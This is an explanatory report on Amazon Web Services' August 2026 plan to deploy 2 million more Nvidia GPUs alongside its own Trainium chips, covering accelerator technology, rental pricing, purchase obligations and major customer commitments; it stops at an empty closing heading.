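# Amazon's August 2026 order for 2 million more Nvidia GPUs and its own Trainium chips

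## How AWS obtains and rents out AI chips

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the part of Amazon that rents out computing power. Customers run programs on machines in AWS's data centres and pay for what they use. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's sales were running at $184 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up 39.3% from a year earlier. AI is a growing part of that business and needs specialised chips. AWS buys many of them from the American company Nvidia, the leading designer, but it also designs a rival chip called Trainium. In August 2026, AWS and Nvidia said that AWS would deploy 2 million more Nvidia chips during 2027 and 2028. At the time, Amazon was also expanding Trainium and preparing to sell it to other firms.

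An ordinary computer's main processor, the CPU, is good at carrying out varied instructions in sequence. Running an AI model mostly means multiplying very large tables of numbers. These multiplications hardly depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at once. A chip built or adapted for this work is called an AI accelerator. Nvidia's accelerators are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because the company first made them to draw images. Amazon designed Trainium only for AI. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, judge that GPUs remain the flexible default, while custom chips do best on stable, high-volume work. They cite an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of AI accelerator revenue.

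Accelerators train AI models and run them. During training, the chips process a huge body of text or images and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training a large model takes weeks, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that inference made up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

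### Arithmetic, memory and links

Chip makers usually advertise arithmetic speed, measured in trillions of operations a second (teraflops). Arithmetic speed is often the limit in training, and usually in the first phase of inference, when the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in the simplest kind of model the chip must fetch every parameter from memory again for each new token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes this second phase as memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units mostly wait for data.

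*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) supplies the numbers for a small example. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, can read 2,039 gigabytes a second from its memory. Generating each token for a single user requires reading the whole model once, so that user gets at most about 145 tokens a second (2,039 ÷ 14). Each token also takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 14 billion in total. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second, enough for about 22,000 tokens, so serving one user leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused.

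The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip serves many users together and each pass through the parameters yields a token for every one of them. This helps a lot, but the gain is limited because each conversation has its own store of intermediate results for the text so far (the key-value cache), which the chip also has to reread. Patel and Singh put the cache at 2.1 gigabytes for a Llama 2 model of about this size with about 4,000 tokens of text. With ten such conversations, the chip has to read 35 gigabytes on each pass, which the A100 can do about 58 times a second. It therefore produces 580 tokens a second in total, rather than the 1,450 it would produce without the caches, and each user's text appears at less than half the earlier speed.

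A chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory, matters a great deal for inference. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. HBM is costly, and Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. Bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. From 2012 to 2022, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on one standard kind of calculation grew 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

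Slow links between chips can also limit speed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while one of Nvidia's B200 GPUs has about 180 gigabytes of memory. Operators have to split such a model over several chips, which must constantly exchange results, so slow links cause delays. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on text generation, accounts for these delays as well as memory and arithmetic. It found that the best systems with the HBM of that time levelled off at about 750 tokens a second per user on a 405-billion-parameter model.

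The scale-up interconnect is the set of fast links that let the accelerators in one or a few racks work as a single machine. Nvidia's version, NVLink, carries up to 130 terabytes a second among the 72 GPUs of one rack, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*. The network that connects the rack to others carries 28.8 terabits (3.6 terabytes) a second.

### What Nvidia's product names mean

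Nvidia releases a new generation of GPUs about once a year. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, and the H100 and H200 belong to Hopper. The generations after Hopper are, in order, Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra. The B200 is a Blackwell GPU, and the B300 is a Blackwell Ultra GPU.

Longer labels name whole systems. In "GB300 NVL72", the G stands for Grace, a CPU that Nvidia pairs with every two GPUs, B300 is the GPU, and NVL72 means that NVLink joins 72 of them. One GB300 NVL72 is therefore a rack of 72 GPUs. Older documents may use a different count. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calls the coming Rubin rack "VR200 NVL144" because Nvidia was then counting the two pieces of silicon inside each GPU package separately. AWS uses the term UltraServer for a group of tightly linked accelerators,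 Nvidia's or Amazon's, that it rents as one system.

### Renting a chip, or only a model

Customers rent accelerators through Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), the AWS service that rents out computers, which it calls instances. The common Nvidia instances have eight GPUs. AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* lists choices ranging from paying by the second, with no commitment, to committing to a steady amount of use for one or three years at a lower price.

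For accelerators there is also the Capacity Block, a reservation for a fixed period. The customer can book it up to eight weeks ahead, for anything from a day to several weeks, and pays in advance, as ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* explains. In the summer of 2026 AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed these rates in its main US regions:

| Accelerator | Price per chip-hour |
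|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $14.04 |
| Nvidia B200 | $12.36 |
| Nvidia B200 in a rack of 72 | $10.58 |
| Nvidia H200 (standard instance) | $5.97 |
| Trainium2 | $2.24 |

Renting eight B300s for a week thus costs just under $18,900, and renting the full rack for an hour costs $762. One Trainium2 does much less work in an hour than one B200, so its low price does not by itself make it the cheaper choice.

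AWS adjusts these rates to supply and demand, and it raised them in 2026. An instance with eight H200s cost $34.61 an hour in most regions until January, when AWS raised the price to $39.80. On 1 July, AWS raised prices across the service by about 20%, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026), which brought the same instance to $47.76. Its price had risen 38% in about half a year, although Nvidia had already replaced the H200's generation of chips.

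The largest customers sign contracts that run for years, often measured in gigawatts of electric power instead of chips. OpenAI, for example, has committed to about 2 gigawatts of future Trainium capacity, according to Amazon. Jassy says in InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) that large committed capacity is mostly gone through 2027 and that customers have already claimed part of 2028, though AWS keeps some back for people who rent without a commitment.

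The shortage means smaller buyers face stricter contract terms. Aran Khanna, whose company Archera sells insurance on cloud commitments, said that access to a B300 now takes a two-year contract with 25 to 30% paid up front. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) quotes the remark in a passage on smaller GPU clouds, so it may not describe AWS's own terms, and Khanna has an interest in making commitments look risky. Khanna's worry about long commitments is still reasonable, because a three-year contract lasts about two years longer than a chip stays the newest.

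Many customers use AI models on AWS without renting a chip. Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service, gives them access to more than 100 finished models from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The customer's program sends a request over the internet and receives the model's answer. In the sample requests in AWS's *Overview* of Bedrock, the programmer specifies a model, a prompt and sometimes a maximum length, but not a chip. Customers can pay as they go, or reserve dedicated capacity for a model they use heavily.

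This leaves the choice of hardware to Amazon. In October 2025, AWS marketing chief Julia White said that a majority of Bedrock was running on Trainium. The Information's *Amazon's Solution to Tough AI Cloud Margins* (2025) took this as a sign that many AWS customers do not need Nvidia chips. That seems right for customers who only want answers from a model. But customers who rent instances and have written software for Nvidia's GPUs would have to change that software to move to Trainium.

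### Buying from Nvidia and designing in-house

AWS gets most of its accelerators in one of two ways. The first is to buy finished systems from Nvidia. The price covers the chips (which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes to Nvidia's design), the memory, the links, the software and Nvidia's profit margin. AWS has to earn all of that back from the rent, plus the cost of power and buildings, so its own margin can be thin. A week before White's remarks, The Information reported that Oracle, a competing cloud company, kept very little gross profit from renting out Nvidia chips.

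Amazon can also design the accelerator itself. It then pays TSMC to manufacture the chip, memory makers for the HBM, and outside partners to help turn the design into a product. This avoids Nvidia's margin, but Amazon has to pay for engineers and software, which cost about the same for ten thousand chips as for a million. If development costs F in total, each finished chip costs c, and the Nvidia hardware it replaces costs p, Amazon saves money once it uses more than F ÷ (p − c) chips. If the chip is slow or hard to program, it replaces less Nvidia hardware, so p falls towards c and the number of chips needed to break even grows very large.

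Amazon still has to wait for parts when it designs its own chips. Both Amazon and Nvidia depend on TSMC and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that the HBM shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

Analysts compare bought chips with in-house ones by total cost of ownership (TCO), the full cost of running a chip, including purchase, power, housing and networking. They usually state it per chip-hour. The rental prices above also include AWS's profit, which TCO leaves out. Analysts then divide TCO by something the chip delivers, such as tokens, arithmetic or memory bandwidth, and which measure they choose can change how two chips rank.

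### From the first GPU instance to Trainium2

AWS has rented out Nvidia GPUs since 15 November 2010, when it introduced an instance with two Tesla M2050s for $2.10 an hour (*Amazon Web Services Announces Amazon Cluster GPU Instances*, 2010). It aimed the instance at film rendering, engineering and oil exploration, and did not mention AI in the announcement. AWS did not release another GPU instance for general computing until 2016, when its list of likely uses included AI (TOP500, 2016). The company has since added newer generations of Nvidia GPUs.

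Amazon's own chips began with Annapurna Labs, an Israeli firm that Avigdor Willenz founded in 2011. It worked on low-power chips for networking and servers, and had dealt with Amazon since about 2013. Amazon confirmed in January 2015 that it was buying the company. It gave no price, but *Amazon acquires Annapurna Labs for $350m*, in Globes, cites sources who put it at about $350 million. The purchase had little to do with AI at the time. Schultz's *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, which is Amazon's own account, says Amazon bet that chips designed for cloud work would perform better and cost less than general-purpose ones.

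Annapurna's engineers first built Nitro, the hardware that handles networking and storage inside AWS's servers. Graviton, a CPU that competes with Intel's and AMD's, followed in 2018. Inferentia, an accelerator for inference, reached customers in 2019. Amazon announced the first Trainium chip in 2020 and made it generally available in 2022. Trainium2 became generally available in December 2024, and a third generation of Trainium is now in service.

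Before 2025 few people outside Amazon saw Trainium as a serious alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. In September 2025 Ontiveros and colleagues argued that Trainium would revive AWS's growth, but even they called it "a largely unproven chip" and said Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making a bold decision by spending tens of billions of dollars on it. Trainium2's specifications were well below those of each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system. It offered 667 teraflops against 2,500, and memory bandwidth of 2,900 gigabytes a second against 8,000.

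The bet could make sense because Trainium2 had 27% of the Nvidia GPU's arithmetic speed but 36% of its bandwidth. At, say, 30% of the GPU's hourly cost, such a chip would cost more per unit of arithmetic but less per unit of bandwidth. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that Nvidia was clearly ahead on cost per unit of training arithmetic, while Trainium2 was highly competitive on cost per unit of bandwidth. Anthropic was putting much of its effort into reinforcement learning, in which the model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results, and that work was limited more by bandwidth than by arithmetic.

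## What Amazon and Nvidia announced in August 2026

On 26 August 2026 AWS and Nvidia announced a plan to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in AWS's data centres around the world during 2027 and 2028. AWS had already announced more than 1 million in March. Amazon attributes the increase to demand that had since exceeded expectations, and says the new GPUs are for customers' work, from AI agents to scientific research.

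The GPUs will come from the Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra generations, according to The Energy Mag's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deliver 2 Million Additional GPUs*. AWS was already renting out Blackwell Ultra in August. Rubin followed in December, and Rubin Ultra is still to come. Amazon gave no breakdown by generation, and the order's total computing power depends heavily on the mix. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that a Rubin UltraServer has two and a half times the inference performance of the Blackwell Ultra system before it.

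A smaller uncertainty is what counts as one GPU, which Amazon does not specify. By the method Nvidia used for Rubin in 2025, 2 million GPUs would be only 1 million packages. Nvidia now counts whole packages in its rack names, so the companies probably mean 2 million packages.

### GPUs for classified government work

AWS and Nvidia also plan to supply 100,000 GPUs for the US government. The GPUs will go into data centres devoted to AI, which the industry calls "AI factories", and will handle federal and national-security work at Impact Level 6 and above.

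The Pentagon assigns impact levels to cloud services, and a higher level allows a service to hold more sensitive information for the military. Level 2 covers public information, Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified as Secret. "And above" presumably means Top Secret. A Level 6 system has to be separate from unclassified ones, so AWS cannot rent these GPUs to ordinary customers when the government isn't using them.

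The 100,000 government GPUs are probably part of the 2 million, though Amazon does not say so outright. It says the 2 million will go into its global infrastructure "including AI factories", and it uses the same term for the government sites. TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs* also treats the government chips as part of the plan. But AI factories can serve private customers too, and Amazon lists the government GPUs as a separate item with no dates. If they are separate, they raise the total by only 5%, to 2.1 million.

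### The rest of the package

The announcement covered several other products and projects:

- AWS will offer machines with Vera, Nvidia's new CPU, for the ordinary computing that AI agents need, such as running code and using software tools.
- Annapurna Labs will work with NVHBM, Nvidia's custom high-bandwidth memory, in addition to NVLink Fusion, the offer that lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's scale-up interconnect, which AWS had already adopted for future Trainium chips.
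- The two companies are developing faster networking to connect GPUs for large training jobs.
- Customers can use Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open AI models, through Bedrock or on machines they manage themselves.
- Nvidia's software speeds up large data-processing jobs on AWS by up to 3.7 times compared with CPUs, and a similar use of GPUs builds search indexes up to nine times faster.
- Amazon's robotics division is adopting Nvidia's simulation tools and robot hardware for its warehouses.

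Amazon presents the last three as work already under way or on sale, so they are hardly new commitments. IT之家's *亚马逊AWS宣布2027~2028年额外部署200万块NVIDIA GPU* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' joint press release, adds that AWS will also bring in Nvidia's Groq chips, which were part of the March deal but do not appear in Amazon's own account of the August package.

Amazon writes that the expansion "complements Amazon's own custom silicon" and that customers can choose Nvidia GPUs, Trainium or both together. It does not say what proportion of each chip it plans to have. Because Amazon rents out both, it would make these statements whatever the proportions were.

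### From 1 million to 3 million

AWS announced the first million GPUs on 16 March 2026, during GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. It wrote that it "will add" more than 1 million GPUs, including Blackwell and Rubin models, starting that year, but did not say when it would finish (AWS, 2026). Three days later Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president responsible for large data-centre customers, told Reuters that Nvidia's sales to AWS would begin in 2026 and continue through 2027 (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia to sell 1 million chips to Amazon by end of 2027*). The companies did not disclose the price.

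Buck said the purchase also includes Nvidia's ConnectX and Spectrum-X networking equipment. Although AWS has spent years perfecting its own networking equipment and will keep using it, Buck said, it will deploy Nvidia's for its biggest customers and most important AI work.

The order also includes chips that Nvidia developed after a $17 billion licensing deal with the startup Groq in late 2025. Groq's design, which it calls a language processing unit (LPU), is meant for inference. An LPU holds a model's parameters in memory on the processor itself. This memory is far faster to read than HBM but holds much less, so a large model needs many LPUs. The design suits the memory-bound phase of inference. AWS plans to use LPUs with six other kinds of Nvidia chip. Buck told Reuters that inference was "wickedly hard" and that no single chip was enough to do it best.

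The LPUs do not count towards the million, as BTW Media's *NVIDIA to supply up to one million AI chips to Amazon* points out, but smaller GPUs might. In the same March post, AWS announced machines with the RTX PRO 4500, a Blackwell GPU that it recommends for data analytics, video and graphics as well as conversational AI. AWS did not say whether those cards are part of the total, so the first million may not all be the large GPUs that AI developers use for training.

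| | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | More than 1 million | 2 million additional |
| Period | From 2026, with sales through 2027 | 2027 and 2028 |
| Generations | Blackwell and Rubin | Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra |
| Main wording | "will add" | "plan to deploy" |
| Price | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Press reports of "3 million" GPUs, such as IT之家's, add the March and August announcements together. Adding them is justified because Amazon calls the 2 million "additional" and mentions the March plan just before it. Reports that AWS "tripled" its order also use the combined total, which rose from 1 million to 3 million. The August announcement alone is twice the size of the March one.

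Neither figure is the total number of Nvidia GPUs AWS will own, because AWS has been installing them since 2010 and will presumably retire some of the older ones by 2028. AWS could receive more of the 3 million in 2027 than in either 2026 or 2028, because the two programmes overlap that year.

### A plan or a purchase

Many news outlets reported the August plan as a purchase. TechRadar used the headline "Amazon is buying 2 million Nvidia GPUs" but wrote at the start of the article that AWS "plans to add" them. ServerNews published a Russian report based on a Bloomberg story, titled *Amazon купит ещё 2 млн чипов NVIDIA* (2026), or "Amazon will buy another 2 million Nvidia chips". The Energy Mag wrote that the companies were "committing to deploy" the GPUs under a "multi-year agreement".

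Amazon wrote that AWS "will deploy" the GPUs in the summary at the top of its announcement, but that AWS "plans to deploy" them in the full text. Garman used the second, more careful wording again in December.

The verb "deploy" matters because a purchase contract would normally fix a quantity, a price and delivery dates, and state what the buyer owes if it withdraws. The companies published none of these terms in August. In its coverage of the March deal, BTW Media lists the steps that follow an order: the supplier ships the chips, the cloud company installs and connects them, and customers can then rent them. A plan to deploy refers to these later steps and doesn't establish whether AWS has signed an order for all 2 million GPUs.

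The March deal looks firmer, because Buck spoke of sales and Nellis reports that AWS had reached a deal to buy the GPUs. But Buck works for the seller, and that contract's terms are not public either.

Both companies also had reasons to announce a large round number in August. Nvidia published its quarterly results on the day of the announcement. According to a Korean news report (권, 2026, *아마존, 엔비디아 GPU 200만개 추가…엔비디아 "내년 더 성장*), Nvidia used its call with investors to forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year, when the market had expected about 45%. A plan of this size from a leading cloud company made that forecast easier to believe. AWS was short of capacity and wanted customers to know that more was coming. These motives are a reason to want firmer evidence than a press release, though they don't make the plan insincere.

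#### Purchase obligations in Amazon's filings

Amazon's reports to the US securities regulator offer a partial check, because they list payments the company cannot avoid. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) put its unconditional purchase obligations at $103.8 billion as of 31 March, two weeks after the first Nvidia announcement. Of this, $15.8 billion was due in 2027 and $8.5 billion in 2028. The total covers energy, films and other media, property and equipment, and software, but Amazon does not name the suppliers.

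edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies* reproduces the same table for the end of 2025, which shows a total of $84.8 billion, with $8.9 billion due in 2027. The total therefore rose by $19 billion in the quarter when AWS announced the first million GPUs. More than half of the increase is due after 2030, which looks more like long energy contracts than chips for 2026 and 2027.

The amount due in 2027 rose by $6.9 billion. If all of that was for Nvidia GPUs, and AWS was to pay for half of the first million in 2027, the price would be just under $14,000 per GPU. AWS charged $14.04 an hour for a B300 in summer 2026, so it would collect that much in rent from one GPU in about six weeks. Nvidia is very unlikely to sell its newest GPUs so cheaply, so most of the March order was probably not in the table.

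There are two plausible explanations. AWS may have signed the contract after 31 March, or the GPUs may fall under open orders that support normal operations and are "generally cancellable", which Amazon leaves out of the table. If AWS orders GPUs that way, a real order for 2 million might never appear among its purchase obligations. In any case, the March figures are too early to show whether AWS signed anything in August.

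AWS may have good reason to keep an order that it can legally cancel. During a shortage, a buyer that cancels loses its place in the queue, and AWS has already sold most of its large blocks of capacity through 2027. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026) puts customers' commitments to pay Amazon, mostly for AWS services, at $578 billion as of 30 September, up from about $364 billion six months earlier.

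These contracts give AWS a strong reason to install many accelerators. They are weaker evidence that AWS needs Nvidia's chips in particular, since some of the largest contracts, including OpenAI's, involve Trainium.

The most likely reason for AWS to slow down is money. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026 and substantially more in 2027. Over the 12 months to September, its spending on property and equipment exceeded its operating cash flow by $42.4 billion, mainly because of AI. If investors lost patience or demand weakened, AWS could delay some of the GPUs without breaking any public promise.

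The August announcement most likely means that AWS firmly intends to install about 2 million more GPUs but has kept some freedom over when they arrive and which generations it takes. A binding order for all of them may exist, but the companies have not shown one.

### Progress by December 2026

The period for the 2 million GPUs starts in January 2027, so AWS was not yet due to have installed any. On 1 December, at AWS's annual re:Invent conference, Garman said, as quoted by Haranas, "we plan to deploy 2 million more over the next two years". The number and period match those announced in August, so he was referring to the same order. Garman also said that AWS had already built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs, but did not say how many it contained.

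On the same day, AWS made its first Rubin systems available, an UltraServer and a smaller instance, both named P7. Nvidia had said in January that its partners would offer Rubin products in the second half of 2026, with AWS among the first, so the launch was on schedule. Customers can now rent one of the three generations in the August plan that they could not rent when the companies announced it. AWS did not say how many Rubin GPUs it had installed.

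Progress on the million GPUs announced in March is harder to judge, because Amazon's public counts combine Nvidia's chips with its own. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, cited by BTW Media, Amazon said that more than 2.1 million AI chips had arrived over the previous 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. Most of those chips arrived before the March announcement, so they are little help in judging how much of that deal Nvidia has fulfilled.

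In late October, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate Amazon would install about 2.25 million chips in a year, but Jassy did not say what share came from Nvidia. Amazon's third-quarter results list Nvidia among the customers that had signed new agreements with AWS. This shows that Nvidia buys services from AWS, but it does not confirm any order for GPUs.

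## Amazon's chip business and its deals

Amazon does not publish revenue for Trainium alone. It gives investors one figure for its chips combined, which covered Trainium and the Graviton CPU in February 2026 and has also included AWS's Nitro networking and storage hardware since April. The figure is an annual run rate, meaning the revenue Amazon would make in a year at the latest pace. For AWS as a whole, Amazon calculates the run rate by multiplying the latest quarter's sales by four. If it uses the same method for chips, the $25 billion run rate it reported in July means chip revenue was a little over $6 billion in the second quarter.

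The table also shows AWS's backlog, which is revenue that customers have contracted for but AWS has not yet earned.

| Quarter | Reported | Chip run rate | Chip growth on a year earlier | AWS backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | February 2026 | Over $10 billion (without Nitro) | Over 100% | $244 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 29 April | Over $20 billion | Over 100% | $364 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 30 July | Over $25 billion | Over 100% | $496 billion |
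| Q3 2026 | 29 October | No new figure from Jassy | Over 100% | $578 billion |

In MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Jassy says chip revenue grew nearly 40% in one quarter, much less than the apparent doubling of the run rate between February and April. At that growth rate, the $20 billion run rate reported in April implies about $14 billion at the end of 2025, well above the "over $10 billion" that Amazon reported in February for Trainium and Graviton. Nitro probably accounts for part of the difference, though "over $10 billion" could also have meant $12 billion or $13 billion.

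In July Amazon (2026) also reported a run rate of more than $25 billion for AWS's AI business. This total overlaps with the one for the chip business. Rent from Trainium presumably counts towards both, rent from Nvidia GPUs only towards the AI total, and most rent from Graviton only towards the chip total. Some reports have confused the figures. The Chinese summary in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July call, lists more than $25 billion each for Trainium and Graviton, but in the English text of the same transcript Jassy gives that amount for the whole chip business.

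In his October remarks, Jassy again put chip growth above 100% a year but did not update the total, according to the Chinese translation in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

All of this revenue comes from rent, and the price of an EC2 instance also covers electricity, the building, memory and AWS's profit, so the figure isn't comparable with what a chipmaker earns by selling chips. AWS would have earned much of this revenue without designing any chips, by renting out Intel's CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

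The larger benefit to Amazon is probably lower cost. In a letter to shareholders that Amazon (2026) published in April, Jassy forecast that Trainium would, "at scale", save tens of billions of dollars of capital spending a year. He also forecast an operating margin several percentage points higher than if AWS relied on other companies' chips for inference. For the third quarter, Jassy told investors that customers had saved more than $2 billion by using Amazon's chips, but he did not say what they would otherwise have bought.

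### The $50 billion estimate

In the same letter, Jassy wrote that the chip business would have a run rate of about $50 billion if it stood alone and sold the chips it produced in 2026 to AWS and other companies. This is his best-known figure, and it was more than twice the $20 billion Amazon was then reporting for the same chips.

Most of the gap comes from timing. Suppose Amazon makes a chip that it could either sell for $100 or rent out for $40 a year over five years. A sale brings in the whole $100 at once. Renting brings in $200 in the end, but no more than $40 in the first year. Suppose also that Amazon doubles its production every year and that new chips go into service, on average, halfway through the year. Most of its fleet is then always new, and its rental income comes to about $58 for every $100 of chips it made that year. If production stopped growing, the rental business would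 eventually look bigger than the sales business, at $200 for every $100. (The prices here are invented.)

The estimate also requires a price for chips that Amazon does not yet sell to anyone, and Jassy did not give one. AWS would be by far the largest buyer, so Amazon would be both buyer and seller in most sales. Doubling the price would double the chip unit's revenue from AWS and raise AWS's costs by the same amount, without changing Amazon's overall profit. Amazon also could not report the sales to AWS as revenue, because a company's consolidated accounts leave out what one division sells to another.

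Jassy's $50 billion estimate is still useful for comparing Amazon with companies that sell their chips. On the April call he said that, as far as Amazon could tell, it had one of the three largest data-centre chip businesses in the world, presumably based on that figure. Even so, Amazon is far behind Nvidia, the leader. Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*, puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $89 billion in a single quarter, about seven times the $12.5 billion a quarter that Jassy's estimate implies. Nvidia's figure had also risen 117% in a year, so at that rate Amazon's chip business could more than double every year without gaining on Nvidia.

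TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) has since suggested that revenue, growing more than 100% a year, could reach $100 billion by the time Amazon ships its first chips to outside buyers. This figure doubles the hypothetical $50 billion, not the $25 billion run rate, so it depends on the same assumed sales to AWS.

### What customers have promised

In April 2026 Jassy said Amazon held more than $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium. In October he said commitments for Trainium and Graviton had each grown more than 20-fold in a year. The multiple is large mostly because the starting point was small. If Trainium's commitments were still close to $225 billion in October, they were about $11 billion or less a year earlier.

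Nearly all of the growth seems to come from two customers, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Each has committed more than $100 billion to AWS. If the $225 billion includes both commitments in full, they make up roughly nine-tenths of it.

| Customer | Announced | Chips | Size | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early 2026 | Trainium | Over $100 billion to AWS, including about 2 gigawatts of Trainium | Starts in 2027; Amazon's results give no end date |
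| Anthropic | April 2026 | Trainium, current and future generations | Over $100 billion; up to 5 gigawatts | Reportedly 10 years |
| Meta | April 2026 | Graviton | Tens of millions of cores | Undisclosed |
| Uber | By April 2026 | Graviton4 and Trainium3 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

#### Anthropic

In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) announced that Anthropic would secure "up to" 5 gigawatts of Trainium to train and run its Claude models, so Anthropic could take much less. The deal's dollar value looks firmer, as Jassy told investors that it was over $100 billion. He also said the deal came too late to be included in the $364 billion backlog at the end of March. According to Ehsan, the deal's term is reported to be ten years but has not been confirmed.

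The growth in Amazon's backlog is some evidence that these deals are contracts and not only announcements. The backlog rose by $120 billion in the first quarter, when Amazon announced OpenAI's commitment, from the $244 billion given in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. It rose by another $132 billion in the second quarter, when the Anthropic deal should have been added. Amazon does not break the backlog down by customer, but the increases are about what one would expect if it included nearly the full value of each deal.

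Anthropic's $100 billion commitment may not cover all 5 gigawatts. It works out to $20 billion per gigawatt, while OpenAI's commitment comes to about $50 billion per gigawatt of Trainium. The gap may arise because part of OpenAI's money goes to other AWS services, or because the two contracts differ in length and price. But the simplest explanation is that Anthropic has committed to pay for only part of the 5 gigawatts and can take the rest if it needs it.

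Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, which makes the deal harder to interpret as evidence of demand. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investments. In the second quarter, it recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from those investments. That was nearly twice its operating income of $27.5 billion.

If Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on AWS, Amazon reports revenue that began as its own cash. Amazon also has a reason to offer Anthropic unusually good terms, since it profits when Anthropic grows, but outsiders can't see the price Anthropic pays. Anthropic has a reason to favour Amazon's chips because Amazon is a shareholder.

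Still, Amazon's investment can't explain the whole commitment. In April Jassy cited reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $30 billion a year. The commitment of $100 billion over ten years averages $10 billion a year, which Anthropic could pay from customer revenue.

Anthropic had also been using Trainium at scale before it signed the deal. TrendForce reported in 2025 that Anthropic was running Claude on a system with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Anthropic depends on its models and, as Ehsan notes, also buys Nvidia systems, so it would be unlikely to keep Claude on bad hardware just to please Amazon, a shareholder. The deal is therefore good evidence that Trainium works for a developer with many skilled engineers and a close relationship with Amazon, but much weaker evidence of what a company without those advantages would choose.

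#### OpenAI

OpenAI's commitment has less of a track record. Its use of Trainium capacity begins to build up only in 2027, so as of December 2026 almost all of the committed use is still in the future.

In July Jassy told investors that customers were signing contracts of at least five years for most of AWS's AI capacity. Amazon expects a server to last at least five or six years and to earn back its cost in a little less than three. A five-year contract therefore covers most of a Trainium server's working life, so the customer takes on much of the risk that the chip becomes outdated. AWS still bears the risk that customers can't pay, which is concentrated because two AI developers account for most of the commitments.

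#### Meta and the smaller customers

Meta's agreement, which Amazon announced in April 2026, covers Graviton CPUs, not Trainium chips. Meta will use tens of millions of Graviton cores, the individual processing units on a CPU, for the ordinary computing behind its AI agents. At 100 cores per chip, for example, 20 million cores would be 200,000 chips. Amazon did not disclose the agreement's price or length, and it published no terms for another agreement it signed with Meta in the third quarter.

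Meta pays for computing from its own large profits, so its agreement is better evidence of demand than a deal with a company Amazon finances. Jassy also wrote in the April letter that two large customers had asked for all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026, which Amazon refused because other customers needed it. Both cases help explain why the chip business is growing, but they involve CPUs, so they provide little evidence about whether Trainium can replace Nvidia's GPUs.

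The other Trainium customers Amazon names appear to be much smaller users, though Amazon gives no amounts for any of them. Uber is using Trainium3 to train the models behind its ride service, and Graviton4 to match riders with drivers. Pinterest is adopting Trainium, as are start-ups including Poolside, TwelveLabs, Odyssey and NEURA Robotics. Amazon has since made a deal for most of the technology and staff of Decart, another named customer.

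Amazon's claims about scarcity fit this pattern of a few very large buyers. In April Jassy said that Trainium2 had largely sold out, that customers had taken nearly all of Trainium3, and that they had already reserved much of Trainium4, which was then about 18 months from general release. In October he said that short-term capacity on an older generation of Trainium was selling for more than it had in the first half of the year. A rising price for an old chip is better evidence of demand than selling out, since a supplier can sell out by making very few chips. But AWS had also raised its rates for reserved Nvidia GPUs in 2026, so the increase may reflect only a general shortage of accelerators.

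### From renting chips to selling them

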